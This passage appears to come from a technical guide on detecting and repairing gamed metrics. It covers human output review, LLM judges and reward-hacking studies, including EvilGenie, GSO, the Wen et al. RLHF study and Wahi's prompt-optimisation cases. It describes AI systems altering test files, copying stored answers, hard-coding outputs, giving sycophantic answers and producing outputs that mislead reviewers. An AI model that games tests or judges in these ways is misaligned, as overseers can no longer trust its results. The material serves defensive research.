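Using the control to pick a checkpoint puts it under light optimisation pressure. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each control reading has a standard error of 0.02, as in the table of invented scores. The highest of the ten readings will be about 0.03 too high on average. With 500 readings, which a team can easily collect by comparing training settings over several months, the highest will be about 0.06 too high.

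Scoring fresh outputs from the chosen checkpoint removes this kind of error, because the new sample has new noise. It does not help if the control consistently gives a certain style too high a score. Each round of selection then favours models with that style, and their fresh outputs also score too high. Adding the control to the reward makes this much worse.

A careful team therefore keeps a third measurement until the end and uses it, instead of the metric or the control, to report how good the final model is. If the result is disappointing and the team changes the training in response, it has used the third measurement for selection too, and it must use a new measurement to report the next result.

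## Reviewing outputs by hand

A control score can show that a run has gone wrong, but someone has to read the outputs to find out what happened. Reading can also reveal faults that the metric and the control share. In automatic program repair, researchers published impressive results for several years before anyone systematically checked the repaired code.

### Patches that passed their tests

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that the evolutionary repair program described earlier had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software such as the PHP and Python interpreters. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, reportedly fixed 24 of 24 and 54 of 105. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) could find no systematic study of whether the patches were right. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, they reran the tests and analysed every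 patch that passed. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered 2 of the 105 defects. The last column counts patches that amount to removing one statement or block, or to inserting one command that exits a function or the program early.

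The other 304 GenProg patches failed on the test suite's own inputs, and all of them came from two programs. For libtiff, an image library, most test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and did not check the image. For PHP, the scoring code used the patched version of PHP to run the test script, so a bad patch could break the script in a way that counted as a pass.

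Most of the plausible patches were wrong for a different reason. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. Some patches deleted security checks, and one left a compression program unable to unpack ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues supported these verdicts with a failing test case for each wrong patch and a comparison of the patches with the software developers' own fixes. They then corrected the scripts, added the new tests and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none.

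They also built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Like AddCarbon among the molecule generators, Kali is a trivial program that matched serious ones on the metric used to judge them.

In an earlier study, developers answered questions about maintaining code patched by GenProg, and it took them less effort than code with human-written patches. Qi and colleagues point out that the study doesn't show whether any of the developers thought the patches were incorrect. Reviewers judging whether code is easy to maintain can miss that it doesn't work.

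Program-repair researchers now usually count plausible and correct patches separately. Some newer coding benchmarks add held-out tests and LLM judges, because their users cannot read every program.

### Which outputs to read

A first review might use four samples.

| Sample | Outputs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs from the optimised model | 60 | How often are outputs bad? |
| Random outputs from the starting model | 60 | Were they already bad before optimisation? |
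| Highest-scoring outputs | 40 | How does the metric fail? |
| Outputs on which the metric and the control, or two sub-scores, disagree most | 40 | Which measurement is wrong? |

At three minutes each, 200 outputs take one reviewer ten hours. Programs and long documents take much longer.

Estimating how often a fault occurs requires a random sample. Suppose ten of a model's 10,000 outputs are degenerate. A random sample of 60 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. If the degenerate outputs have the highest scores, the top 60 includes all ten, and a reviewer can see what they have in common. But 17 per cent of the top 60 are then degenerate, compared with 0.1 per cent of the whole set, so the top scorers can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Qi and colleagues could find both how often bad patches occurred and what they had in common because they analysed every plausible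 patch.

The random sample should come from the outputs that people will use. If a program picks the best of 100 candidates for each prompt, the practitioner should sample from its picks, not from all the candidates. Taking one output per prompt is also safer, because ten outputs for the same prompt often share a fault and so provide less information than outputs for ten different prompts.

The disagreement sample should include cases in both directions, because an output with a low metric score and a high control score may be a good one that the search is about to discard.

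### How many outputs to read

If a share p of all outputs is bad, the chance that n random outputs include no bad one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a fraction p of outputs is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in n random outputs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of bad outputs is below about 3/n. After 60 clean outputs, the rate could still be up to 5 per cent, or 500 bad outputs in 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean outputs.

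One bad output among 60 raises the upper limit to 7.7 per cent, and two raise it to 10.1 per cent. The practitioner should fix the sample size in advance, because reading until the result looks acceptable produces limits that are too low.

Comparing two models takes more outputs than checking one. If optimisation raises the rate of bad outputs from 5 to 15 per cent, samples of 60 from each model will show a statistically significant difference less than half the time. Samples of that size can reliably detect only a much larger decline in quality. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 5 to 15 per cent requires about 140 outputs from each model.

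These figures all assume that a reviewer recognises every bad output. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the limit for a clean sample becomes 3/(sn). The practitioner can estimate s by mixing in outputs known to be bad, such as the winners of a genetic attack. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted outputs, s is 0.7, and a clean sample of 60 is consistent with a bad-output rate of up to about 7 per cent. Planted outputs are often cruder than real faults, so the true value of s is probably lower.

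### Hiding the scores

A reviewer who knows that an output scored 0.98 may look for reasons to justify the score. Someone who isn't reviewing should therefore shuffle the four samples into one list, remove the scores, training steps and model names, and withhold the key until all verdicts are recorded.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after training, without telling them which version had written each answer. Each reviewer saw each question only once, since a person who sees a question again may judge the second answer more accurately.

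Optimised outputs often have a recognisable style, so blinding may fail even when the labels are removed. To check this, each reviewer can finish the review and then guess which outputs came from the optimised model. If the guesses are mostly right, the practitioner should treat the comparison between the two models with more caution.

### What to record

The reviewer should write down whether the output has the target quality before explaining why. It also helps to record which passage is at fault and whether the reviewer checked the doubtful claim or merely found it believable. The record should include how long the review took, because a verdict reached in 20 seconds on a long program is weak evidence.

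A confidence rating takes almost no effort to add and is useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model. The researchers scored each proposal's aims, its approach and the proposal as a whole from 1 to 5, and wrote a note. For each group of three proposals, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

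Once the verdicts are final, the practitioner adds the scores back and looks first at the bad outputs that scored well. The notes show whether these outputs share one fault or have several different ones.

### Measuring agreement

Two people should review at least part of the sample independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most outputs are good. Suppose two reviewers read 100 outputs and each marks ten as bad, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 outputs. Yet two people who each marked ten at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

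κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many bad outputs both reviewers missed. If they miss outputs independently and everything they marked is really bad, the total number of bad outputs is about 10 × 10/5, or 20. Between them they found 15, so both missed about five. The real number is probably higher, because if one reviewer misses a bad output, the other is more likely to miss it too.

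Low agreement may mean that the reviewers are careless, or that nobody has defined the target quality well enough. Baig and colleagues faced both problems. When researchers first compared two proposals, they agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Pairs of researchers then discussed their differences and revised their scores. Overall agreement did not improve, at 49 per cent afterwards, but among judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Each of the last two figures is based on only about 70 comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

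Recordings of the discussions show that in 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which talking can correct. In 23 per cent, the two expected different results from the research, and in 21 per cent they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would not have settled these differences. Practitioners should keep the verdicts reviewers gave before the discussion, because agreement afterwards partly reflects how persuasive one reviewer was.

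### Human review and automated detectors

Nobody can read everything a busy system produces, so developers use automated detectors to choose what people read. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detectors with human review. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and change the test files. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers.

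They looked for cheating in three ways:

- held-out tests, made by hiding up to ten of each problem's original tests from the agent
- a program that detected changes to the test files
- LLM judges, which read the problem and the agent's final code

People then read the cases that any of these had flagged and some that one judge had called heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works on many inputs but does not solve the problem in general. They reviewed 27 cases in all.

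Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristics, and four were false alarms, honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, so checking only the successful solutions would have overlooked them.

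The detector for changed files found six cases, all from one agent, and the submitted solution was correct in every case. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after solving the problem. In the sixth, it had altered the testing program, which Gabor and colleagues counted as reward hacking even though the solution was correct.

The LLM judges did best. Human review confirmed 12 hacks in 308 runs by two of the agents. As judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each missed two of these hacks. GPT-5 raised three false alarms and GPT-4.1 raised two. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the unambiguous problems. Both of GPT-5's misses were on problems with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so it had reason to treat the wrong code as an unintentional error.

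Two misses out of 12 hacks is a miss rate of 17 per cent, but with so few hacks the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 48 per cent. The count also includes only hacks that some detector had flagged. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked the unflagged runs and assumed the rest contained no hacks. Even if they had read 60 of the roughly 280 unflagged runs and found no hacks, about 12 could have remained, as many as they had confirmed.

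Contest problems are also short and well specified. Gabor and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR, working with more complex tasks, found the same miss rate as they did but a higher false alarm rate, 4.6 per cent compared with 1 per cent. Other researchers had less success with LLM judges on large codebases.

Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector of gaming for GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. A patch succeeds if it still passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 per cent of a human expert's speed-up. For each patch, GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's patch and a short rubric on what counts as gaming, and gives several independent verdicts. The majority decides, and its share of the votes is the confidence score. The judge can compare each patch with the expert's, much as Qi and colleagues compared patches with the developers'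 fixes.

By this measure, models gamed an average of 30 per cent of attempts, though the post's summary gives that figure as the maximum. 18 per cent of attempts were gamed and still passed the correctness tests. Hack rates fell as the required speed-up rose, so many of the hacks were too crude to match an expert.

These rates are far above EvilGenie's, where the agents hacked at most about 2 per cent of the unambiguous problems, but the tasks and the definitions of hacking both differ. One EvilGenie agent, Claude Code, hacked 2.1 per cent of those problems and submitted heuristic solutions to another 20.7 per cent. Counting the heuristic solutions as hacks would raise its rate to 22.8 per cent. Reviewers therefore need a written rule for borderline cases before they start.

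Shetty and Jain tuned their detector by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged. This reveals false alarms, but not how many hacks the detector misses. Having a model vote repeatedly does not solve this either, because it may misunderstand a patch the same way every time. A detector calibrated on a small set of examples may not stay accurate on a larger one.

Estimating what a detector misses requires reading some of the outputs it did not flag. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 outputs. A reviewer reads 50 flagged outputs and finds 45 bad, then reads 100 unflagged ones and finds 4 bad. The estimated total is

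300 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.04 = 270 + 28 = 298

so the detector catches about 91 per cent of the bad outputs. The least certain part is the 4 per cent, which could be as high as 9 per cent and would then put the detector's share at 81 per cent. Most of any extra reading should therefore go to the unflagged outputs.

### Outputs that mislead reviewers

Human review is also a measurement that an optimiser can learn to exploit. The risk is greatest when the metric imitates human judgement, as a reward model does, because an output that gets an undeserved high score may also mislead the reviewer.

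Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They trained the question-answering model with reward models based on human judgements. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers relied on a few simple tests. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

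Training made the outputs more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. The share of programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the reviewers' false-positive rate rose by 18.3 points. For answers to questions, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The trained model gave selective or invented evidence for its wrong answers, and its wrong programs had fewer of the common errors that people look for.

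Three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Before training, reviewers were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, while guessing between the two options would be wrong half the time. Reviewers with more time might have been misled less often.

A more serious objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They think these bugs may explain much of the result. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer post, Chandna and colleagues say they do not dispute that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

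The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training with human feedback produces misleading models. It is better evidence that reviewers can accept more wrong outputs after an optimiser has exploited a flawed reward, because the study's reviewers did so, whatever had gone wrong in training. Anyone reviewing outputs to diagnose a metric may well be judging the work of such an optimiser.

A clean review is weaker evidence when reviewers accept more wrong outputs. If they accept 41 per cent of wrong outputs and approve all 60 in a sample, the true error rate could still be up to 8 per cent. If they accept 65 per cent, the limit is 14 per cent. More time helps, but reviewers also need evidence that the optimiser did not train against. A reviewer of programs should write difficult tests as well as simple ones, and a reviewer of answers should look up the quoted evidence.

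### LLM reviewers

Replacing human reviewers with a language model would make large samples affordable, and EvilGenie suggests that this can work for short programs. It works less well when the quality being measured is a matter of expert judgement. Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' ratings into a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' scores were within the range expected by chance.

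The pairs should have been fairly easy, because each had a label from a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. But the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and all ten researchers came from two organisations. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the benchmark measures how well a model predicts the researchers' opinions.

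Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

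Yet models are already good at a related task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed research problem and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the uncertainty ranges from almost no advantage to more than a fourfold one. Models in this test could correct themselves after seeing the results of each experiment, whereas a reviewer of proposals gets no such feedback.

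A practitioner who wants an LLM reviewer should therefore test it on the job it will do. People first label a sample of real outputs, including some degenerate ones. The model then judges the same outputs without seeing the labels, and if it compares pairs, it judges each pair in both orders. Its agreement with the people is no more informative than their agreement with each other. If two experts agree only 53 per cent of the time, as Baig and colleagues' researchers did at first, a model's 53 per cent agreement with one of them is not evidence that it judges well.

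## Locating the fault, repairing the metric and testing again

Once reviewers have found a bad output with a high score, the practitioner has to work out where the score came from. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, reports on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrote prompts and another graded the results. The systems reviewed contracts, checked them against company policy and rated code. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, and most of them start in one of four places:

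- the judge, which misvalues an output
- the scoring code around the judge, which reads its replies and turns them into a number
- the reference labels, which record the supposedly correct answers
- the optimiser's access to its surroundings, such as a folder that contains the answers

Wahi's own fourth group is reward hacking as a whole, which includes tricks that work on the judge. Those tricks still require repairing the judge, so sorting faults by where they occur is more practical.

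### A judge without a rubric

In an early prototype, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. An optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then answered in ordinary prose, without the rating fields that the scoring code expected, so the scoring code silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error, the average distance from the human ratings, improved from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection program promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate, and only a person checking the results noticed the problem.

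Five invented ratings show how a constant can win.

| Repository | Human rating | Original judge | Judge's error | Constant | Constant's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The original judge ranks the five repositories exactly as the human does, and subtracting 1 from its ratings would remove all the error. The constant gives every repository the same rating, but it has the smaller error because a number in the middle of the scale is never far from the human's rating. Counting exact matches would also favour the constant, which matches one rating while the judge matches none.

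A practitioner can guard against this by requiring every judge to have a lower error than the best constant prediction. For mean absolute error, that constant is the median of the human ratings. The original judge in Wahi's prototype would have failed this check, because its error was 0.96 and always predicting 3 gave an error of 0.92. It was therefore unfit to guide the search from the start.

### Telling the four faults apart

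Each test below changes or checks one part of the metric. The order matters because each test depends on the earlier ones having found nothing wrong.

| Place | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Read the judge's raw reply and work out the score by hand | The recorded score is different |
| Access | Run the system again where it cannot reach stored answers | The score falls |
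| Labels | Ask an expert to label the case without seeing the label or the output | The expert disagrees with the label |
| Judge | Ask an expert to grade the output from the same material the judge had | The expert disagrees with the judge |

The order also runs roughly from least to most effort. Reading one raw reply would have been enough to expose the deleted rubric, because the record contained a 3 even though the reply gave no rating. The same test also finds faults that lower scores. In another of Wahi's cases, a new prompt made a system return its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring code crashed on the list, which could leave a good prompt with a score of zero.

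The access test exposed the largest errors. Some systems could read files, and their workspaces still held the results of earlier evaluations, so they found the expected answers and copied them. On a set of 47 contract cases, one system scored 100 per cent with this access and 68.1 per cent after Wahi removed the file tools and the old results. Across six sets of cases, every score of 100 per cent fell to between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

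Removing the tools can itself make a system fail, which may explain part of that fall. One prompt required the system to read a reference file first, and four cases timed out without file access. A cleaner test is to leave the tools in place and plant a wrong answer in the old results. If the system repeats that answer, it must be copying.

Wahi discovered the copying through a badly written test case that required the system to flag the full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. An honest reading of the contract would not produce that answer, but the copying systems gave it. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

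The faulty labels came from a program that processed human reviewers' feedback. It searched each record for a certain piece of text and labelled the contract as compliant if the text was missing, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One such contract lacked legally required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the metric counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt to make its output match the label. A control score based on labels from the same program would have risen too. An expert who read the contract afresh, or anyone who compared the label with the reviewer's comment, would have disagreed with the label.

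In the case described earlier, the judge was at fault. It graded whether the system's reasoning matched a human reviewer's, but gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser told the system to open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of those terms, which raised the pass rate without making the system better at finding defects. Deleting that paragraph and grading the explanations again would show how much of the gain came from wording.

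Rewording the output will not reveal an error that the judge makes regardless of phrasing. One code library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error message. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. Only comparing the judge's grade with an expert's would expose a mistake like that.

### A judge that agreed on 15 cases

One of Wahi's cases does not fit neatly into any of the four places. Wahi tuned a code judge on 15 repositories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 12 of them (80 per cent). On the full set of 54 repositories, the ratings matched for 28 (51.9 per cent). If the 54 included the original 15 and the same 12 still matched, the judge matched the reference on only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent).

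Overfitting is the obvious explanation, since a prompt adjusted repeatedly to suit 15 cases will probably fit those cases better than others. Another possible explanation is the source of the labels. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the repositories, and a language model tuned to imitate them had labelled the other 39, so the judge may agree less with the model's labels than with the engineers' ratings. Asking engineers to rate ten or twenty of the 39 would help to separate the two explanations. The 80 per cent figure was also weak evidence, because 12 matches in 15 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent.

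All of this is one practitioner's account. Wahi used a single family of models, ran most tests once, and had between 9 and 100 cases in each set, usually fewer than 20. The data are not public. The examples show that each kind of fault occurs in working systems, but not how often.

### Repairing the scoring code

A fault in the scoring code is usually the easiest to fix, but the default value must be chosen carefully. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) built a judge that decides whether a customer-service agent completed its task. If the code cannot read the judge's reply, it records a fail. They call this the safe direction, and it is safe as long as the agent is what is being optimised, because an agent gains nothing by confusing the judge.

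Counting unreadable replies as "fail" is much less safe when the optimiser rewrites the judge, as it did in this study. The search kept the rubric whose verdicts agreed most often with the true outcomes of 26 conversations, 22 of which were failures. A broken rubric that produced only unreadable replies would have agreed on those 22, or 85 per cent of the total, while the selected rubric agreed on 20, or 77 per cent. The default of "fail" would have rewarded a deleted rubric, just as Wahi's default of 3 did. Quinn and colleagues avoided this partly by keeping the reply-format instructions outside the text that the optimiser could change.

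Having no default is safer. The code can stop when it cannot read a reply, or count unreadable replies separately and reject any candidate that produces more than a few.

### Gates on each change

Wahi also added a gate that checks every proposed change to a prompt before it takes effect. The gate rejects a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions, tells the system to read files or run commands, or alters the format of its output. Another language model reviews the changes that pass, but it cannot overrule a rejection. After a change takes effect, the program runs the tests again and reverses the change if the score has fallen.

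In about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved all six of the reversed changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. A rule that reverses changes when the score falls can catch ordinary mistakes, but it cannot catch an exploit, because an exploit raises the score.

The count of 13 somewhat overstates the benefit. It includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that a person caught that prompt after the automatic check had promoted it. Two more rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples while the gate allowed one. Wahi did not run the same search without the gate, so nobody knows how much harm it prevented. Simple checks take so little compute, though, that they are worth running even if they prevent very little harm. In one round on 100 cases, proposing and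 reviewing the change took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

### Rewriting the judge

Wahi gained little from rewriting a code judge's rubric by hand. The original judge matched 25 of the 54 reference ratings. Across four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps for certain defects and added verification steps, it matched 23 to 25. The next version kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to give its reasons before its rating instead of after, and it matched 28. Wahi attributes this to models making up reasons to support a rating they have already given. This is plausible, but the gain over the original is three repositories, and most of the reference ratings came from a model.

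Quinn and colleagues used labelled outcomes to improve a rubric. They started with a general rubric and had a 7-billion-parameter model judge a batch of customer-service conversations. A program had already recorded whether each task succeeded by checking the company's database at the end. The model then received the conversations it had misjudged, with their true outcomes, and wrote a better rubric. After about 200 judgements, the best rubric listed five specific requirements, such as confirming that the agent had carried out the request.

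They tested it on 62 new conversations, of which 52 had failed. The general rubric passed 9 of the 52 failures and the new one passed 6, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as about half. In one conversation that only the new rubric caught, the booking system had replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking was complete.

The improvement rests on three conversations and is not statistically significant. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge passed 22 of 47 failures with the new rubric, down from 23. Both rubrics recognised only 2 of the 10 successful conversations, so failing every conversation would have been more accurate than using either rubric. Most importantly, nobody trained an agent against the new rubric. The study tests the judge only on ordinary outputs, and a judge can improve on those while becoming easier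 to exploit, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge did.

### Ensembles, penalties and audits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several repairs in the same training set-up. They trained language models on flawed reward models and measured three exploits: overlong answers, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) and code gaming (writing the expected outputs into a program or tampering with its tests). The table gives their results on sycophancy and code gaming for Llama-3.1-8B.

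| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No repair | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
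| Auditing during training | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Every repair reduced both exploits, but none brought code gaming back near its starting level. Auditing lowered helpfulness by less than a point, while the other repairs lowered it by about 9 to 12 points. Auditing is the researchers' own method, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to it.

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose that quality and each model's error both have a variance of 1, and that half of that error variance is common to all the models. Averaging four models reduces the error variance to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625. The share of a high score that reflects real quality then rises from 50 to 62 per cent, by the formula given earlier for normally distributed errors. It would rise to 80 per cent if the errors were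 independent. With half of the variance in common, it cannexceed 67 per cent, however many models are averaged.

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues searched for answers on which the models in an ensemble disagreed, and retrained a reward model on them. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, this method did slightly better than a plain ensemble, with 47.6 per cent sycophancy and 36.4 per cent code gaming. Beigi and colleagues think it misses exploits that every model in the ensemble rewards, because the models share the biases of their training data. Retraining with another metric added to the reward, which helped in the case of BLEURT, has the same limit.

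A KL penalty leaves the metric alone and restrains the optimiser. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule has a simple form. Its probability for each output is proportional to the starting probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose an exploit starts at one output in a million and earns 1 point more than every other output. With β at 0.1, training can raise it to about 2 per cent of outputs. With β at 0.05, it can reach 99.8 per cent. The right value of β therefore depends on how rare the exploit is and how much it earns, which nobody knows in advance.

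The penalty also gives little protection against an exploit that is already common. At a starting rate of 1 per cent, the same exploit can reach 99.6 per cent with β at 0.1. A genuine improvement that earns an extra point grows by the same factor as the exploit, which helps to explain why the KL penalty reduced the model's helpfulness so much. Stopping early has a similar drawback. For prompts, limiting the number of edits plays a similar role, but Wahi points out that it restricts the text and not the behaviour.

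Auditing tries to penalise only the exploits. Beigi and colleagues first train a "hacker", a language model that looks for answers the reward model overrates. Alongside it they train an "auditor", a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer deserves its reward. The hacker also earns reward for fooling the auditor, so each has to improve in response to the other. Real training then uses

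adjusted reward = reward × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the auditor is. On answers with equally high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, a genuine answer at that average keeps 79 per cent of its reward and an exploit keeps 4 per cent. (Rewards have to be positive, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it.)

Retraining the reward model on the same hacker's answers left code gaming at 32.3 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent with the auditor, so reading the internal activity seems to add something beyond better data. The method needs access to that activity, so it can't be used with judges available only through another company's service. An auditor also has to be trained on the right kind of exploit. One trained on sycophancy or overlong answers was only a little better than chance at recognising code gaming. Because the auditor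 no longer changes during real training, it is one more fixed metric that the model might learn to exploit in a long enough run.

### Netflix's video metric

Video engineers have publicly attacked, diagnosed, repaired and retested a quality metric called VMAF. Netflix developed it to predict how good a compressed video will look to viewers. VMAF calculates several sub-scores by comparing the compressed video with the original, and a model trained on viewers' ratings combines them into a score that normally runs from 0 to 100. Companies and open-source projects use VMAF to compare encoders, the programs that compress video, so encoder developers have a reason to raise their VMAF scores.

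*Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) changed the colour and contrast of videos in ways that raised VMAF while SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original, stayed the same or improved. It warned that developers could use this to cheat in comparisons. The gains were only 5 or 6 per cent, but encoder developers soon exploited VMAF more heavily. Google added a mode to libaom, an AV1 video encoder, that raised VMAF by processing the picture before compressing it. This mode needed 37.91 per cent less data for the same VMAF score, whereas tuning for VMAF without the processing step saved only 4.69 per cent.

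Netflix's diagnosis went through the sub-scores one at a time. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traced the gains to two of them. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's information survives. For each small region, it works out a factor g by which the contrast has changed. If the processing adds no noise, the region's score is

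log₂(1 + g²r) / log₂(1 + r)

where r is the strength of the picture's detail relative to the noise in human vision. Compression blurs a picture, so g is usually below 1 and so is the score. Multiplying all the contrast by 1.5 makes g equal to 1.5. With r at 10, the score is then 1.32, so the altered picture counts as better than a perfect copy.

The other sub-score, the detail loss metric (DLM), normally gives no credit for detail stronger than the original's. It does give credit when vertical and horizontal detail have grown in proportion, because that suggests a deliberate increase in contrast.

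Netflix's "no enhancement gain" (NEG) version of VMAF caps both sub-scores by limiting g to 1 and removing DLM's extra credit for stronger contrast. Li tested NEG on a single frame of a standard test video, with VMAF's usual limit of 100 switched off.

| Frame | VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread out by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
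| Compressed by libaom, ordinary mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The repair reversed the ranking of the two compressed frames. The tuned frame had been ahead because of its DLM score, which was 1.04 against the ordinary frame's 0.99. It did worse than the ordinary frame on three of the four levels of detail that VIF measures. Li also found that NEG agreed with human ratings about as well as VMAF did on two collections of compressed videos. NEG scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower than VMAF scores, so anyone who switches to NEG has to adjust their thresholds.

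VMAF's higher scores for contrast were partly justified, because moderate sharpening can make a video look better. Li objects that VMAF keeps raising the score even when the sharpening is excessive, and that a comparison of encoders should measure compression alone. The standard version and NEG are therefore meant to measure different qualities. Fora Soft's *vmaf neg*, a glossary entry by a video software company, recommends the standard version for predicting viewers' opinions and NEG for comparing encoders.

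### The attack on the repaired version

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) then ran an optimiser against both versions. They collected 618 videos, applied common adjustments to brightness, contrast and sharpness, and used a genetic algorithm to find the settings that raised the score most. To save time, they tuned the settings on only the first 10 frames of each video, but in the examples they checked, the gain persisted over 300 compressed frames.

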